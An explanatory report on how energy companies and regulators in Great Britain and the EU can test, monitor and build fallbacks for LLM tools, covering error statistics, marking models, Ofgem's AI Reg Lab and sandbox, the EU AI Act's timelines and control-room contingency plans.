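A useful test shows how often a tool is wrong on the questions it will get in use, and how much harm those errors could do. EPRI's benchmark measures general models on power-sector questions, but a company or public body also has to test its own tool with its own documents. Ofgem has published findings from discussions of several AI uses and expects its first technical tests to begin in early 2027.

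### Choosing the questions

A company has to know which AI tools it has before it can test them. The Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors, the professional body for internal auditors in the UK and Ireland, held a meeting of audit leaders and audit committee members from the energy sector. According to the institute's *Ofgem AI Assurance Call for Input*, some companies keep registers of their AI, while others are still trying to find out where they use it. Staff may use chatbots that nobody approved, and suppliers may build AI into ordinary business software, such as an LLM in a billing system.

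The next step is to define the decision that the tool will inform. If an energy supplier wants a retrieval tool to help its call handlers, the test should measure whether the tool's answers would lead handlers to tell callers the right thing. A wrong paragraph number might not matter on the phone, but it would matter if the supplier used the same tool to draft a letter to the regulator.

The supplier can then grade the possible errors by their consequences and set a limit for each grade. These limits are invented:

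| Grade | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | The tool gives the wrong opening hours for the billing team. | 5% of answers |
| Serious | The tool says a customer must pay for energy used too long ago to charge for. | 1% of answers |
| Grave | The tool suggests a morning appointment for a caller who smells gas. | Any such error in testing stops the launch |

It should set these limits before the test. Managers who have already seen a result of 3% may find reasons why 3% is acceptable.

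The best source of test questions is a random sample of real calls from a whole year, including winter storms and price changes. Questions that staff write from memory tend to have a clear answer in the rule book, while real callers leave out their tariff, confuse the supplier with the network company, or ask about two bills at once. The supplier also has to keep some questions from the people who build the tool. If they adjust its instructions until it passes, the final score measures how well they fitted the tool to those questions.

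Some questions should have no answer in the supplier's documents, such as the amount of a government grant that ministers haven't yet announced. Suppose the tool gets 6 of 300 answerable questions wrong. On 60 unanswerable ones, it abstains 45 times and makes up an answer 15 times. Its error rate is 2% on the first set and 25% on the second. If 5% of real questions are unanswerable, the rate on real calls would be about

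0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 25% = 3.15%

Simply pooling the 360 test questions would give 5.8%, because the test contains far more unanswerable questions than real calls do.

The supplier also has experienced call handlers answer the same questions, with their usual time limit and rule book. It then puts all the answers into the same format, so that the tool's neat paragraphs don't identify it. Experts mark the answers without knowing who or what wrote them.

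Two experts should mark each answer and compare which ones they marked as wrong, because a high overall rate of agreement can hide a lot of disagreement about errors. Suppose each expert marks 15 of 300 answers as wrong, but only 6 answers are on both lists. The experts agree on 282 of the 300 answers, or 94%, but on only 6 of the 24 that at least one of them marked as wrong. They need to discuss the other 18, and perhaps make the marking rules clearer, before anyone relies on the error rate.

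### What 300 questions can show

If a tool makes no errors on 300 randomly chosen questions, its true error rate could still be about 1%, by the 3/N rule from the discussion of incident records. At 50,000 questions a month, that rate would mean 500 wrong answers.

Now take the tool that got 6 of the 300 wrong. Its measured error rate is 2%, but another 300 questions would probably give a slightly different figure. A common method, the Wilson interval, keeps every true rate p that is reasonably compatible with the measured rate m:

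|m − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the typical random variation in the measured rate for a true rate p and n test questions. The factor 1.96 gives 95% confidence. With m = 0.02 and n = 300, the interval runs from about 0.9% to 4.3%, so the supplier can't tell from this test whether the tool meets a 3% limit.

Both calculations assume that the 300 questions are independent. They might not be if, for example, the testers took 30 rules and wrote ten versions of a question about each. If the tool gets either all ten versions right or all ten wrong for each rule, the test gives only 30 independent results. Even if the tool made no errors, its true error rate could still be nearly 10%.

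A comparison with staff is also less certain than it may look. Suppose the call handlers got 12 of the same 300 questions wrong, twice as many as the tool. Both were wrong on 3 questions, the tool alone on another 3, and the handlers alone on 9. Only the 12 questions that one got right and the other got wrong help show which is better. If the tool and the handlers were equally good, each of those 12 would be equally likely to favour either, and a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 would happen about 15% of the time. So the tool may well be better than the handlers, but the evidence is weak. Even if the tool makes fewer errors, the supplier might still prefer the handlers if one of the tool's errors was about a gas leak.

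Testing a tool on random questions reveals very little about rare, serious errors. If 2% of callers report a smell of gas, a random sample of 300 calls will include about six of them. A tool that answers all six correctly could still be wrong on up to 39% of such calls. The supplier needs a separate test of, for example, 300 questions about gas leaks. If the tool answers them all correctly, its error rate on these calls is probably below 1%.

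Even a 1% error rate may be too high. If the supplier gets 50,000 questions a month and 1,000 are about a smell of gas, that rate would mean ten dangerous answers a month. The supplier would need about 3,000 questions without an error to show that the rate is below 0.1%, and it may not have that many recorded calls. A simpler option is to have ordinary software show the handler a fixed emergency message, but somebody then has to test whether the software recognises a report of a gas smell when the caller says that the boiler smells of rotten eggs.

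Testers can also look for the wording most likely to make the tool fail, a method called red teaming. For example, they might have the caller insist that the smell is probably just the drains. If 9 of 300 such questions produce a dangerous answer, the supplier has nine specific faults to fix that a random sample might never have found. The 3% failure rate can't be applied to real callers, because the testers chose unusually difficult wording.

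### When another model does the marking

Expert marking is slow, so many testers have a second LLM compare each answer with a model answer.

Suppose a tool is wrong 2% of the time. The marking model catches 70% of the wrong answers but also fails 3% of the right ones. It will report an error rate of

0.02 × 70% + 0.98 × 3% = 4.3%

If the developers halve the true error rate to 1%, the reported rate falls only to 3.7%, because most of the reported errors are correct answers that the marking model wrongly marked as errors.

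A tester who knows how the marking model behaves can correct for this:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

With the figures above, the formula recovers the true rate of 2%. But the result is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. If the tester believes the marking model fails 4% of right answers instead of 3%, the corrected error rate falls to 0.5%. To measure the false alarm rate, experts might check 300 right answers and find that the model failed 9 of them. The Wilson interval for 9 in 300 runs from 1.6% to 5.6%, so the tool's true error rate could be anywhere from zero to about 4%. The catch rate is even harder to measure, because the experts need many wrong answers.

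The marking model may also miss the most important errors, because any checking model may make the same mistakes as the tool it checks. Where its answer key is out of date, it will reject correct answers and accept outdated ones.

It is therefore better to use the marking model to find answers for experts to check than to rely on its error rate. Experts can check every answer it fails, and a random sample of those it passes to estimate how many errors it missed. They should also check all answers to high-stakes questions, whether or not the model passes them.

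### From the test to real calls

Even a good test can't show how call handlers will use the tool. Before handlers start using it, the supplier can run it in the background, where it drafts answers to live calls that the handlers don't see. This shows whether real questions differ from the test questions, without any caller getting wrong advice from the tool.

In the next stage, some handlers use the tool and others work as before. The supplier should choose the first group at random, because volunteers may be better than average with computers. It should also keep each handler in one group rather than assign calls individually. Otherwise, a handler who learns a wrong rule from the tool may repeat it on a later call without the tool, and the error would unfairly count against the calls taken without it.

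The pilot should measure the accuracy of what callers hear. If a tool is wrong 2% of the time, 3% of callers could get wrong answers if handlers sometimes misread its correct ones, or only 1% if handlers catch many of its mistakes. Frontier Economics, in *Response to Ofgem's call for input on AI assurance* (2026), points out that having a human reviewer is not evidence that the review works. It recommends testing what human involvement changes in practice, and the experiments on reviewers support this advice.

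Frontier Economics also recommends measuring a tool's benefits against what would happen without it. Suppose callers now wait 40 minutes and a third of them hang up. A tool that shortens the wait could help people who currently get no answer, and a test that only compares answers would miss this benefit. But the supplier would have to show that callers got through sooner and that the advice was right.

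### Watching for changes

After launch, the supplier can have experts mark a random sample of answers each week. Suppose the tool's normal error rate is 2% and the supplier checks 100 answers a week. The supplier should expect about two errors, but some weeks will have four or five by chance. If it investigates whenever it finds six or more, it will have a false alarm about once every 15 months.

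The check can be slow to detect a real change. If the error rate doubles to 4%, the check will take about five weeks on average to detect it. With 10,000 answers a week, the tool would by then have given about 1,000 more wrong answers than usual. A larger sample would find the problem sooner but cost more. The supplier can also take extra samples from the most serious topics and from calls in which the handler rejected the tool's answer.

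The five-week delay is a strong reason to retest before any planned change. Suppose the LLM's supplier replaces it with a newer version. The tool gets 6 of the 300 test questions wrong both before and after the update, so its score doesn't change. But the update has corrected four of the old errors and introduced four new ones, one of which could be about a gas leak. The testers therefore have to compare the results question by question and repeat the whole set of grave questions.

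Updating the language model can change how it works with the rest of the tool, even if the new model is better in general. The new model might be less strict about following an instruction to abstain, or might read a table of tariffs differently. The old test results apply to a combination of model, instructions and documents that no longer exists. The same is true if the supplier changes the search software or adds a new rule book, though a smaller retest may be enough for a minor change. When a rule changes, somebody must also correct the test's answer key.

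A company may not know that a supplier has updated its tool. The Chartered IIA says that AI within third-party systems can leave organisations with limited transparency and access to information. An energy company could require its software suppliers to give notice of updates and keep the old version running until the retest is complete. It could also run a fixed set of questions every night to detect unannounced changes. If the model that marks the tool's answers is updated, the testers should have it mark a batch of old answers that experts have already marked, to check that any change in the error rate comes from the tool rather than the marking model.

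Frontier Economics lists events that should trigger a review, including a material model update, a change in what the software may do, repeated corrections by customers, worse results for one group, and a failure at another company that uses the same supplier. It also distinguishes monitoring, which shows whether the tool still performs as expected, from review, which assesses whether it is still the right choice. A tool could stay within its 2% limit for a year and still be worth replacing if a better one had appeared.

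### What Ofgem's exercises can show

Ofgem describes its AI Reg Lab as a table-top exercise. Energy companies and their partners bring a real or hypothetical use of AI and discuss its risks with a panel of experts. The discussion can show which risks the company should test for, but it can't measure how often the tool fails.

The October 2025 exercise covered two hypothetical uses, according to Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab October 2025* (2025). One was an LLM chatbot that would analyse customers' feelings to help identify vulnerable people and pass them to a human. The other would use machine learning to plan infrastructure. Participants worried about misclassification and customers who struggle with digital services. They also discussed audit trails and "kill-switches".

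A customer who depends on an oxygen machine at home may write a calm message about a planned power cut. An expert on the panel could point out that a chatbot that checks messages for distress might miss this customer. To find out how many such customers the chatbot misses, the company would need messages from customers whose circumstances it already knows.

The February 2026 exercise dealt with an actual pilot. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026), published in April, describes a generative AI system that would organise old equipment records and fill in missing details, partly with synthetic (software-generated) data. Participants wanted users to be able to tell original records from details the AI had inferred. They warned that synthetic data could introduce safety-critical errors or create misplaced confidence.

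A company could test such a system by hiding details it already knows, such as the installation year in 300 complete transformer records, and checking how often the AI restores them correctly. This would probably overstate the AI's accuracy, because real gaps aren't random. Paperwork for the oldest transformers is more likely to be missing, and those transformers may also be the hardest to date. The company would therefore need to send engineers to inspect a sample of the transformers whose records are actually incomplete.

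A second Ofgem report titled *AI Reg Lab* (2026), published in August, covers the July 2026 exercise on using AI to support investment decisions. Participants agreed that people must remain accountable for these decisions and that nobody should rely on a recommendation for a major investment if they can't explain or challenge it. That is sensible, but managers' ability to challenge a recommendation should be tested too, because an LLM can write a convincing explanation for a wrong one. Testers could give the tool a false maintenance cost and see whether managers notice it in the explanation.

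All three sets of findings are participants' views, and Ofgem says they don't represent its own position. They are anonymous and contain no error rates, so another company can use them to identify possible problems but not to judge how well a particular product works.

The AI technical sandbox should produce more direct evidence. In June 2026, after a consultation that drew 32 responses, Ofgem approved it as a 12-month pilot. Selected companies will test AI on agreed data in an environment separate from live systems and real customers. Ofgem's *AI technical sandbox consultation outcome* (2026) compares it with the regulator's other schemes:

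| Scheme | What happens | Evidence it could provide |
|---|---|---|
| AI Reg Lab | A company discusses a use of AI with experts. | Which risks and rules apply |
| AI technical sandbox | A company tests AI away from live systems. | How the AI performs and fails under test conditions |
| Energy Regulation Sandbox | A company runs a live trial with some flexibility in the rules. | Effects on real customers and operations |
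| Future Regulation Sandbox (proposed) | Ofgem tries out possible changes to its rules. | Whether a new rule would work |

Ofgem plans to publish guidance for participants in autumn 2026 and open applications late that autumn. The first tests should start in early 2027, and a summary of the lessons should follow by the end of that year. Passing a test won't count as regulatory approval.

Respondents asked for tests that cover whole workflows, including how the AI fits with existing processes, rather than the model alone. Ofgem says the tests can include operational processes in a simulated setting. Such a test could show, for example, that a correct alarm summary reaches the operator too late. But staff who know they are in a test may check the AI's output more carefully than they would at the end of a night shift.

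Companies may test these tools with representative, anonymised or synthetic data, and in some cases operational data. Synthetic data lets them test how a tool handles a storm that has never happened, but it may lack the misspelt names and contradictory records that cause trouble in real work. Test questions written by an LLM might also be unusually easy for another LLM to understand.

Some respondents wanted technology companies and start-ups to be able to lead a project. Ofgem limited this role to licensees, other market participants and operators of essential services, to make it clear who is accountable. Technology companies can still take part as partners. The rule should also make real data easier to access, though a start-up with a good product will need to find an energy company willing to sponsor it.

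The public may not learn the error rate of any particular tool, because Ofgem intends to publish combined findings without confidential information. Companies also choose which projects to submit, and Ofgem selects among them, so the results may not be typical of AI across the sector.

### The argument over assurance

In June 2026, Ofgem's *AI assurance* (2026) asked companies and others how they show that their AI works as intended. It divides assurance into design, testing, deployment, monitoring and review, and lists possible evidence such as risk assessments, stress tests, independent audits and incident reports. Early discussions had suggested that the sector had no shared view of how much evidence was enough, and that companies had limited ways to monitor AI in real time. Ofgem accepted responses until 12 August and introduced no new requirements in the document.

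Frontier Economics argues against a universal limit on error rates. It wants each company to compare different ways of setting up a tool, choose the one with the greatest benefit within the law, and set limits suited to that use. A single limit of 2%, for example, would rule out a drafting tool that made obvious, harmless errors in 5% of its outputs, but allow a tool that gave dangerous advice to 1% of callers who smelled gas. A company could also meet the limit by having its tool answer only easy questions.

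Frontier Economics also warns that demanding perfection could deprive customers of useful advice. Suppose 10,000 customers use a tool to choose a tariff. The tool saves 9,500 of them £80 each and costs the other 500 £120 each, so customers gain £700,000 overall. But if 300 of those 500 are among the 1,000 customers with prepayment meters, that group gets bad advice 30% of the time, compared with about 2% for everyone else. The consultancy accepts that average benefits can hide this kind of harm and don't excuse a breach of the rules. It wants companies to examine how errors are distributed across customers, and it treats the correction or compensation owed to a customer as a separate question from whether the launch was reasonable.

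Oxera, an economics consultancy, wants Ofgem to require continuous monitoring and tests against "messy, real-world data" instead of relying on static audits. It also wants quantitative, risk-based limits to replace vague requirements such as "algorithmic fairness". These limits could vary by use, so the two consultancies partly agree. Their main difference is that Oxera wants Ofgem to require more and leave less to companies.

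Frontier Economics is right that one error rate can't suit every tool. But a company that sets its own limit has an incentive to choose one its tool already meets. Recording the limit and the reasons for it before the test would reduce this problem and let Ofgem challenge a limit that seemed too high. Ofgem could still set a common minimum for a few serious errors, such as wrong advice about gas leaks, where the harm is much the same at every supplier. Frontier Economics says it is discussing these questions with companies considering AI, so it may have a commercial interest in a flexible approach.

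The Chartered IIA is more concerned with who checks the evidence, and wants Ofgem to recognise internal audit as a key source of independent assurance rather than treat outside auditors as the default or the only credible choice. Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board and audit committee, so they can be independent of the team that built or bought the tool. However, they are not fully independent of the company, and the Chartered IIA, as their professional body, naturally favours a larger role for them.

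Internal auditors can check things that a single outside test can't, such as whether the team kept its test questions secret, left failed runs out of the results, or retested after the last update. The Chartered IIA says that auditors' role is not to duplicate the technical testing of models, and that they may need specialists. It also warns that automated controls can get worse over time. For a tool that could endanger people, a company might have outside specialists rerun the tests and have internal auditors check throughout the year that staff act on the results.

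Some problems become visible only when reports from several companies are compared. If a chatbot gives wrong advice to two oxygen users at each of 15 suppliers, each supplier may treat its two cases as isolated mistakes, while a regulator with all 30 reports could see a pattern. Frontier Economics suggests that Ofgem look for such patterns, including common faults in shared models. Companies could also combine their test results. If 20 suppliers each asked the same tool 300 different questions about gas leaks and found no errors, the 6,000 results would suggest an error rate below about 0.05%. This would work only if all 20 suppliers used the same model, instructions and documents, and many would not.

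Ofgem's *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector* is a consultation on a proposal to introduce good practice guidance. Such guidance would describe what good evidence looks like, but would not by itself oblige a company to run any particular test. According to the call for input, Ofgem will review the responses in autumn 2026 and then decide whether to go ahead. If the case is strong, it intends to consult on the details in early 2027.

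## What limits and fallbacks do regulators expect?

Regulators expect a utility to keep its service safe when an AI tool fails, but they mostly leave the company to decide how. In Great Britain, the binding duties come from licence conditions and general law, and Ofgem's guidance explains how to apply them to AI. The European Union has passed a law specifically on AI, but the part that matters most to utilities does not apply until December 2027.

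### What Ofgem's guidance asks for

Ofgem issued the second edition of its guidance, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), on 13 May. It describes good practice that supplements the existing rules, so a licensee does not break a rule merely by departing from it. The licence conditions are binding, including those on treating customers fairly and having the capability to operate. A supplier that ignored the guidance and had no plan for correcting its chatbot's mistakes would struggle to argue that those mistakes were unforeseeable. Ofgem considers the present rules adequate for AI but says it may change its approach as the technology develops.

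Ofgem's guidance starts from the view that AI systems "cannot be fully tested, nor completely explained", because they depend on training data, do complex tasks and accept a huge range of inputs. Ofgem contrasts them with conventional software, which "may be fully tested". This contrast is a little too sharp, because conventional software can also have too many possible inputs to test. If each of 400 alarms can be on or off, there are 2^400 combinations, or about 10^120. But engineers can read the rules in a conventional alarm filter to predict how it will handle an untested combination, which they can't do with an LLM.

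Ofgem therefore expects the broader system around the AI, including the people in it, to contribute much of the overall reliability. For example, a company may never be able to prove that its LLM omits fewer than one vital alarm in 10,000, but it can thoroughly test a fixed list of protection alarms and display that list beside the LLM's summary.

Companies should also work out how a tool could fail or how staff could misuse it, and check that the surrounding system would limit the effects. That may require an engineered safeguard or a person who can step in. The dangers Ofgem identifies include staff losing skills after AI takes over a task and good results being overreported. A company can detect drift in a tool's behaviour by comparing it with an independent system, such as a different AI, a digital twin or conventional software. It should also be prepared to recover from a failure.

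Ofgem's good practices on failure and recovery are sensible, but Ofgem does not specify how soon staff must be able to work without a tool or how often they should practise doing so. It asks for "proportionate" measures throughout, which rightly allows lighter treatment for a letter-drafting tool than for a control-room tool. However, this also allows a company to claim that one vague paragraph about recovery is enough.

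### The EU's rules for safety components

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. According to a commentary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, for utilities this class covers AI that its maker intends as a safety component in running the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Broadly, a safety component is one that protects people or plant, or that would endanger them if it failed. Many summaries of the Act omit the safety-component condition, including Pinsent Masons' *AI will transform the energy industry in time*, which describes AI systems used in critical infrastructure as high-risk.

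The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable. The National Law Review reports that the new date for critical infrastructure is 2 December 2027. AI built into products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as machinery, has until 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

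A system that reaches the market before the duties start is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply regardless. The Act gives them until August 2030, a separate deadline included in the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. This could matter to a waterworks run by a city council.

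The AI Act also covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to be accurate enough for its purpose and to perform consistently throughout its life. The supplier must state the system's accuracy in the instructions. The system must also withstand errors and faults, and the Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this.

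Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that people can understand its limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it. The utility using the system must assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend its use if the utility has reason to think it presents a risk to health or safety. The duty to suspend is a legally binding fallback, which Ofgem's guidance doesn't provide.

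An advisory LLM falls outside the utility category if its intended purpose is unrelated to protecting people or plant. A chatbot that explains bills or a tool that finds old invoices for a maintenance planner would be outside it. An LLM that a public body used to judge who qualifies for benefits could still fall into another high-risk category. A tool that tells operators which lines are safe to re-energise would probably be inside the utility category. Having a person make the final decision doesn't take a tool out of the category. Cuatrecasas' *Draft guidelines AI systems*, another law firm's summary, reports that the European Commission treats only the intended purpose as decisive.

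The alarm-summary tool is harder to classify. If its supplier sells it for preparing the morning meeting, it is probably outside the high-risk category. If the supplier sells it for use during storms, it could be high-risk, because a missing alarm could endanger someone. The supplier might then rely on the Article 6(3) exception for systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only do preparatory work and don't materially influence a decision. That would be a weak argument for a summary that operators read just before switching. A company that gives a tool a new, high-risk purpose can take on the supplier's duties, so a utility can't avoid them by buying the meeting version and using it in storms.

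The Commission's guidance on such cases, *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), is not yet final. It states that it is not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* notes that the Commission resisted pressure to read the category broadly. A utility in doubt might therefore guess that its tool falls outside the category, but it could not be sure until a court ruled.

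Some duties, such as transparency, still apply to LLMs outside the high-risk class. AKOS notes that suppliers of text-generating AI that was on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to mark its output as artificial. The label lets customers know that software wrote an answer but doesn't show whether the answer is correct.

### Outcomes or fixed rules?

Ofgem generally sets the outcome it wants and lets companies choose the method. It argues that prescriptive rules would have to cover every eventuality, which is very difficult when the technology changes quickly. A prescriptive rule can also be unhelpful, for example if it required every AI answer to display a supporting source. In the experiment with dermatology questions, doctors whose first answer was right switched to the LLM's wrong answer more often when a source seemed to support it.

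Under fixed rules, a company can know in advance whether its plan is adequate, whereas under an outcome-based approach it may find out only after an accident that it wasn't. The UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026) acknowledges that many regulatory frameworks were designed for static, predictable systems. It warns that if expectations are unclear, organisations may avoid AI that is technically ready, or go ahead without adequate safeguards. Compliance with fixed rules is also easier to check. An inspector can use a logbook to confirm that a control room practised working without its AI tool twice last year, but needs expert judgement to decide whether its arrangements were "proportionate".

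Ofgem overstates the difficulty, because a rule can be useful without covering every eventuality. A regulator could require every control room to have a way to switch off an AI tool, keep records of its outputs and practise working without it, and leave everything else to the company. These requirements would make sense for almost any technology. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum time for keeping logs but requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so much will depend on technical standards and on how regulators apply them.

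### Advice for plant and control rooms

CISA and its eight partner agencies set a firmer limit in their guidance of 3 December 2025. Because AI may hallucinate, they say that LLMs "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology. This wording does not rule out an LLM that only advises. However, one reason the agencies give, that false information could reach the people who make the decisions, applies equally to an advisory tool.

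The agencies also say that operators should set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, such as a minimum level of performance. Processes that use AI should be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control, and emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. Staff need to keep their manual skills and learn to check an AI's output by other means, including voltage readings, vibration sensors and their own senses.

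Many limits and fallbacks depend on the utility's contract with its supplier. CISA and its partners advise utilities to ask whether a product can run on their own premises without a constant internet connection, and to keep the ability to switch off its AI features. They also want suppliers to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice. The guidance creates no legal duties, but a utility can make it binding on a supplier by writing it into the contract.

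The UK, US and Canadian nuclear regulators have published joint principles on developing AI for nuclear plants. Ofgem lists their paper, along with several international standards, among the frameworks it continues to review, so the paper is a useful reference for ordinary energy licensees but they are not required to follow it.

Britain's rules may become firmer. Yu's *AI deployment in electricity networks*, an independent review commissioned by the government and published on 8 September 2026, makes recommendations in four areas. One is clear governance as AI systems become more autonomous. Another is a move to "AI-enabled, risk-based operation and planning", which would make any AI failure more serious. The recommendations do not bind Ofgem or the companies. The government plans to respond in a strategy that may propose changes to legislation or regulation, and it is collecting evidence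 until 6 November.

### Five fallbacks

None of these bodies gives a standard set of fallbacks with deadlines, so each company has to draw up its own. The table lists five fallbacks in order of how much they disrupt normal work. The triggers and times are invented examples.

| Fallback | Trigger | Owner | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | The tool's confidence is below the cut-off, or it finds no document in force. | The manager responsible for the tool, who sets the cut-off | A few seconds |
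| Pass to a person | The tool abstains, or the user disputes the answer. | The team leader on duty | Two minutes for a phone call, one working day for a licence question |
| Use a fixed rule or approved text | The subject is an emergency, or nobody is free in time. | The safety or compliance manager who approved the text | Immediately |
| Revert to the manual procedure | The tool is unavailable, or a check finds a vital omission. | The shift manager | Five minutes |
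| Withdraw the tool | The tool makes a grave error, keeps failing or changes without explanation. | A named senior manager | 15 minutes to suspend it, one working day to decide what happens next |

A company should sometimes skip the earlier steps on the list. For example, a customer who types that the kitchen smells of gas needs the approved emergency message without waiting for the tool to abstain or for a call handler to become free.

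Passing questions to employees works only if enough of them are available to answer. Suppose a chatbot answers 2,000 questions an hour and passes on 5% of them. At six minutes each, those 100 questions would occupy ten employees. If the chatbot failed completely, the service would need 200 employees. No supplier keeps that many in reserve, so a realistic plan would be to show approved answers to the most common questions and reserve staff for urgent cases. A manager might also lower the confidence cut-off to shorten a queue, which would let more wrong answers through. The plan should therefore specify who may change the cut-off and require them to record any change.

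Someone with the authority to suspend a tool has to be at work when it fails. If only a director can suspend the alarm tool and it fails at 2 a.m., the control room may keep using it until the director wakes up. The plan could let any shift manager suspend the tool but only the senior manager restore it. Restoring has the stricter rule because doing it too early could cause another accident, while suspending the tool unnecessarily for one night usually causes some delay and inconvenience.

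A company that withdraws a tool also has to deal with the answers people have already used. If a chatbot has misled customers, the supplier still has to trace them and correct what they were told. A maintenance plan based on a faulty summary also needs correcting, because the crew may not start work until weeks after the company withdraws the tool.

### A plan for an alarm-summary tool

In the storm case, a summary omitted the only alarm that showed a fault on Line 12. In a similar invented control room, an LLM on a supplier's computers updates a summary of alarms every 30 seconds, and ordinary software on the utility's own computers uses fixed rules to compile a separate list of protection alarms. The plan has to cover at least three problems.

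**The supplier has an outage.** The greatest danger is that the last summary stays on the screen and looks current. Each summary should show when the tool wrote it and how many alarms it covers, and the display should remove it after one minute without an update. The operator then uses the fixed-rule list. At five seconds an alarm, one person needs about 33 minutes to read 400 alarms. If the rules pick out the 40 most important, reading those takes a little over three minutes, which is within the five minutes the table allows. A second operator starts on the full list in case the rules missed something.

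The operators leave a line's breaker open until they have finished checking the line. This may keep customers on an undamaged line waiting another 20 minutes for power, but it avoids sending current into a fallen wire. The shift manager restores the summary after it has run without interruption for 30 minutes, but never partway through a switching plan. The senior manager does not need to approve this, because the tool was not suspended for giving wrong output.

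A high overall availability figure can be misleading because outages may cluster during storms. A tool that works 99.9% of the time is down for about nine hours a year. If outages were random, a control room with 50 hours of severe storms a year would lose the tool for only about three minutes of them. But a storm can cut the communications link to the supplier. If half of the outage time fell during storms, operators would be without the tool for more than four of those hours. Running the model on the premises would avoid relying on that link, though the utility's own computers can fail too.

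**The supplier changes the model without notice.** An outage is obvious, but after a silent change the summaries may look exactly as they did before. CISA's advice on disclosure would not necessarily help, because a supplier that believes its new version is better has no improper advice to report. The utility can replay 50 recorded storms every night and check that the tool reports the vital alarms in each. If a new version misses a vital alarm in 4% of such storms, the chance that at least one of the 50 reveals the problem is

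1 − 0.96^50 = 0.87

or 87%. That leaves a 13% chance that the change gets through, and running the same 50 recordings again the next night may give the same results.

The utility therefore also needs a check on live summaries. The software that compiles the protection alarms can compare its list with each summary and warn the operator if the summary omits an alarm. This is the kind of independent conventional system that Ofgem suggests, and it works even if nobody knows the model has changed. It can fail if the summary mentions Line 12 but misstates what happened there, so the operator should still read the alarm list before re-energising a line.

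When either check fails, the shift manager suspends the tool within 15 minutes. The manager responsible for the tool asks the supplier what changed and, if the contract allows, returns to the earlier version. Someone also rereads the alarms behind every summary staff have opened since the last successful test, starting with any summaries that operators used for switching.

**Staff have lost practice.** The first two plans assume that operators can still work from the alarms. Suppose operators needed four minutes to find the fault in a recorded storm before the utility bought the tool, but need nine after two years of using its summaries. The written procedure has not changed, but operators can no longer finish it in the six minutes available in the storm case.

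New staff are a bigger problem, because refresher training will not help people who never learned the skill. If a control room has 20 operators and replaces four each year, after three years up to 12 of them may never have worked without the tool.

The training manager could have every operator work through a recorded storm without the tool four times a year, and time them. At two hours a session, this would take 160 hours a year for 20 operators. Anyone who is too slow or misses a vital alarm would practise again within two weeks, and wouldn't work alone on a storm shift until then. If most of the team is too slow, the utility should use the tool less in ordinary work, even if the tool is performing well, because the utility no longer has a fallback.

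Practice won't solve the problem if there is too much work to do by hand. The government's *Vision* reports that the control room balancing Britain's electricity system issued more than 200,000 instructions in June 2025, ten times as many as in December 2023. Staff could not handle ten times the instructions with a manual procedure written for the earlier workload. A utility in this position needs simpler automation to fall back on, or a way to reduce the work, such as postponing less urgent switching.

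### Do these fallbacks work in practice?

No utility appears to have published an account of withdrawing an LLM tool, or of an exercise in which its staff had to work without one. Companies may well do both without disclosing it, since Ofgem's good practices don't include publishing the results.

The best-documented withdrawals are of documents rather than tools. South Africa's government withdrew its draft AI policy and the two US judges withdrew their rulings, and they could all start again. A control room can't take back a command that has already made a line live, so these cases provide little evidence about whether a control room's fallback would be fast enough.

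The guidance from CISA and its partners includes a fictional worked example in which an organisation uses AI to predict generator failures 30 days in advance. The organisation judges success by a 25% cut in downtime, a 15% cut in maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness. None of these measures shows whether staff could maintain the generator without the AI. The example also mentions only one risk of a wrong prediction, that the organisation might replace equipment too early. Missing a real failure would usually be worse and is also the error most likely to test the fallback.

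A rehearsal record would be better evidence than a written plan if it gave the date, the participants, how long they took and which alarms they missed. Even if staff revert to the manual procedure in time in all ten of ten rehearsals, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, with 95% confidence. Those rehearsals may also have been easier than a real failure if everyone knew the date in advance and the tool was switched off at eleven in the morning. Ofgem's sandbox could allow companies to test harder conditions safely, for example by cutting off an alarm tool without warning during a simulated storm.
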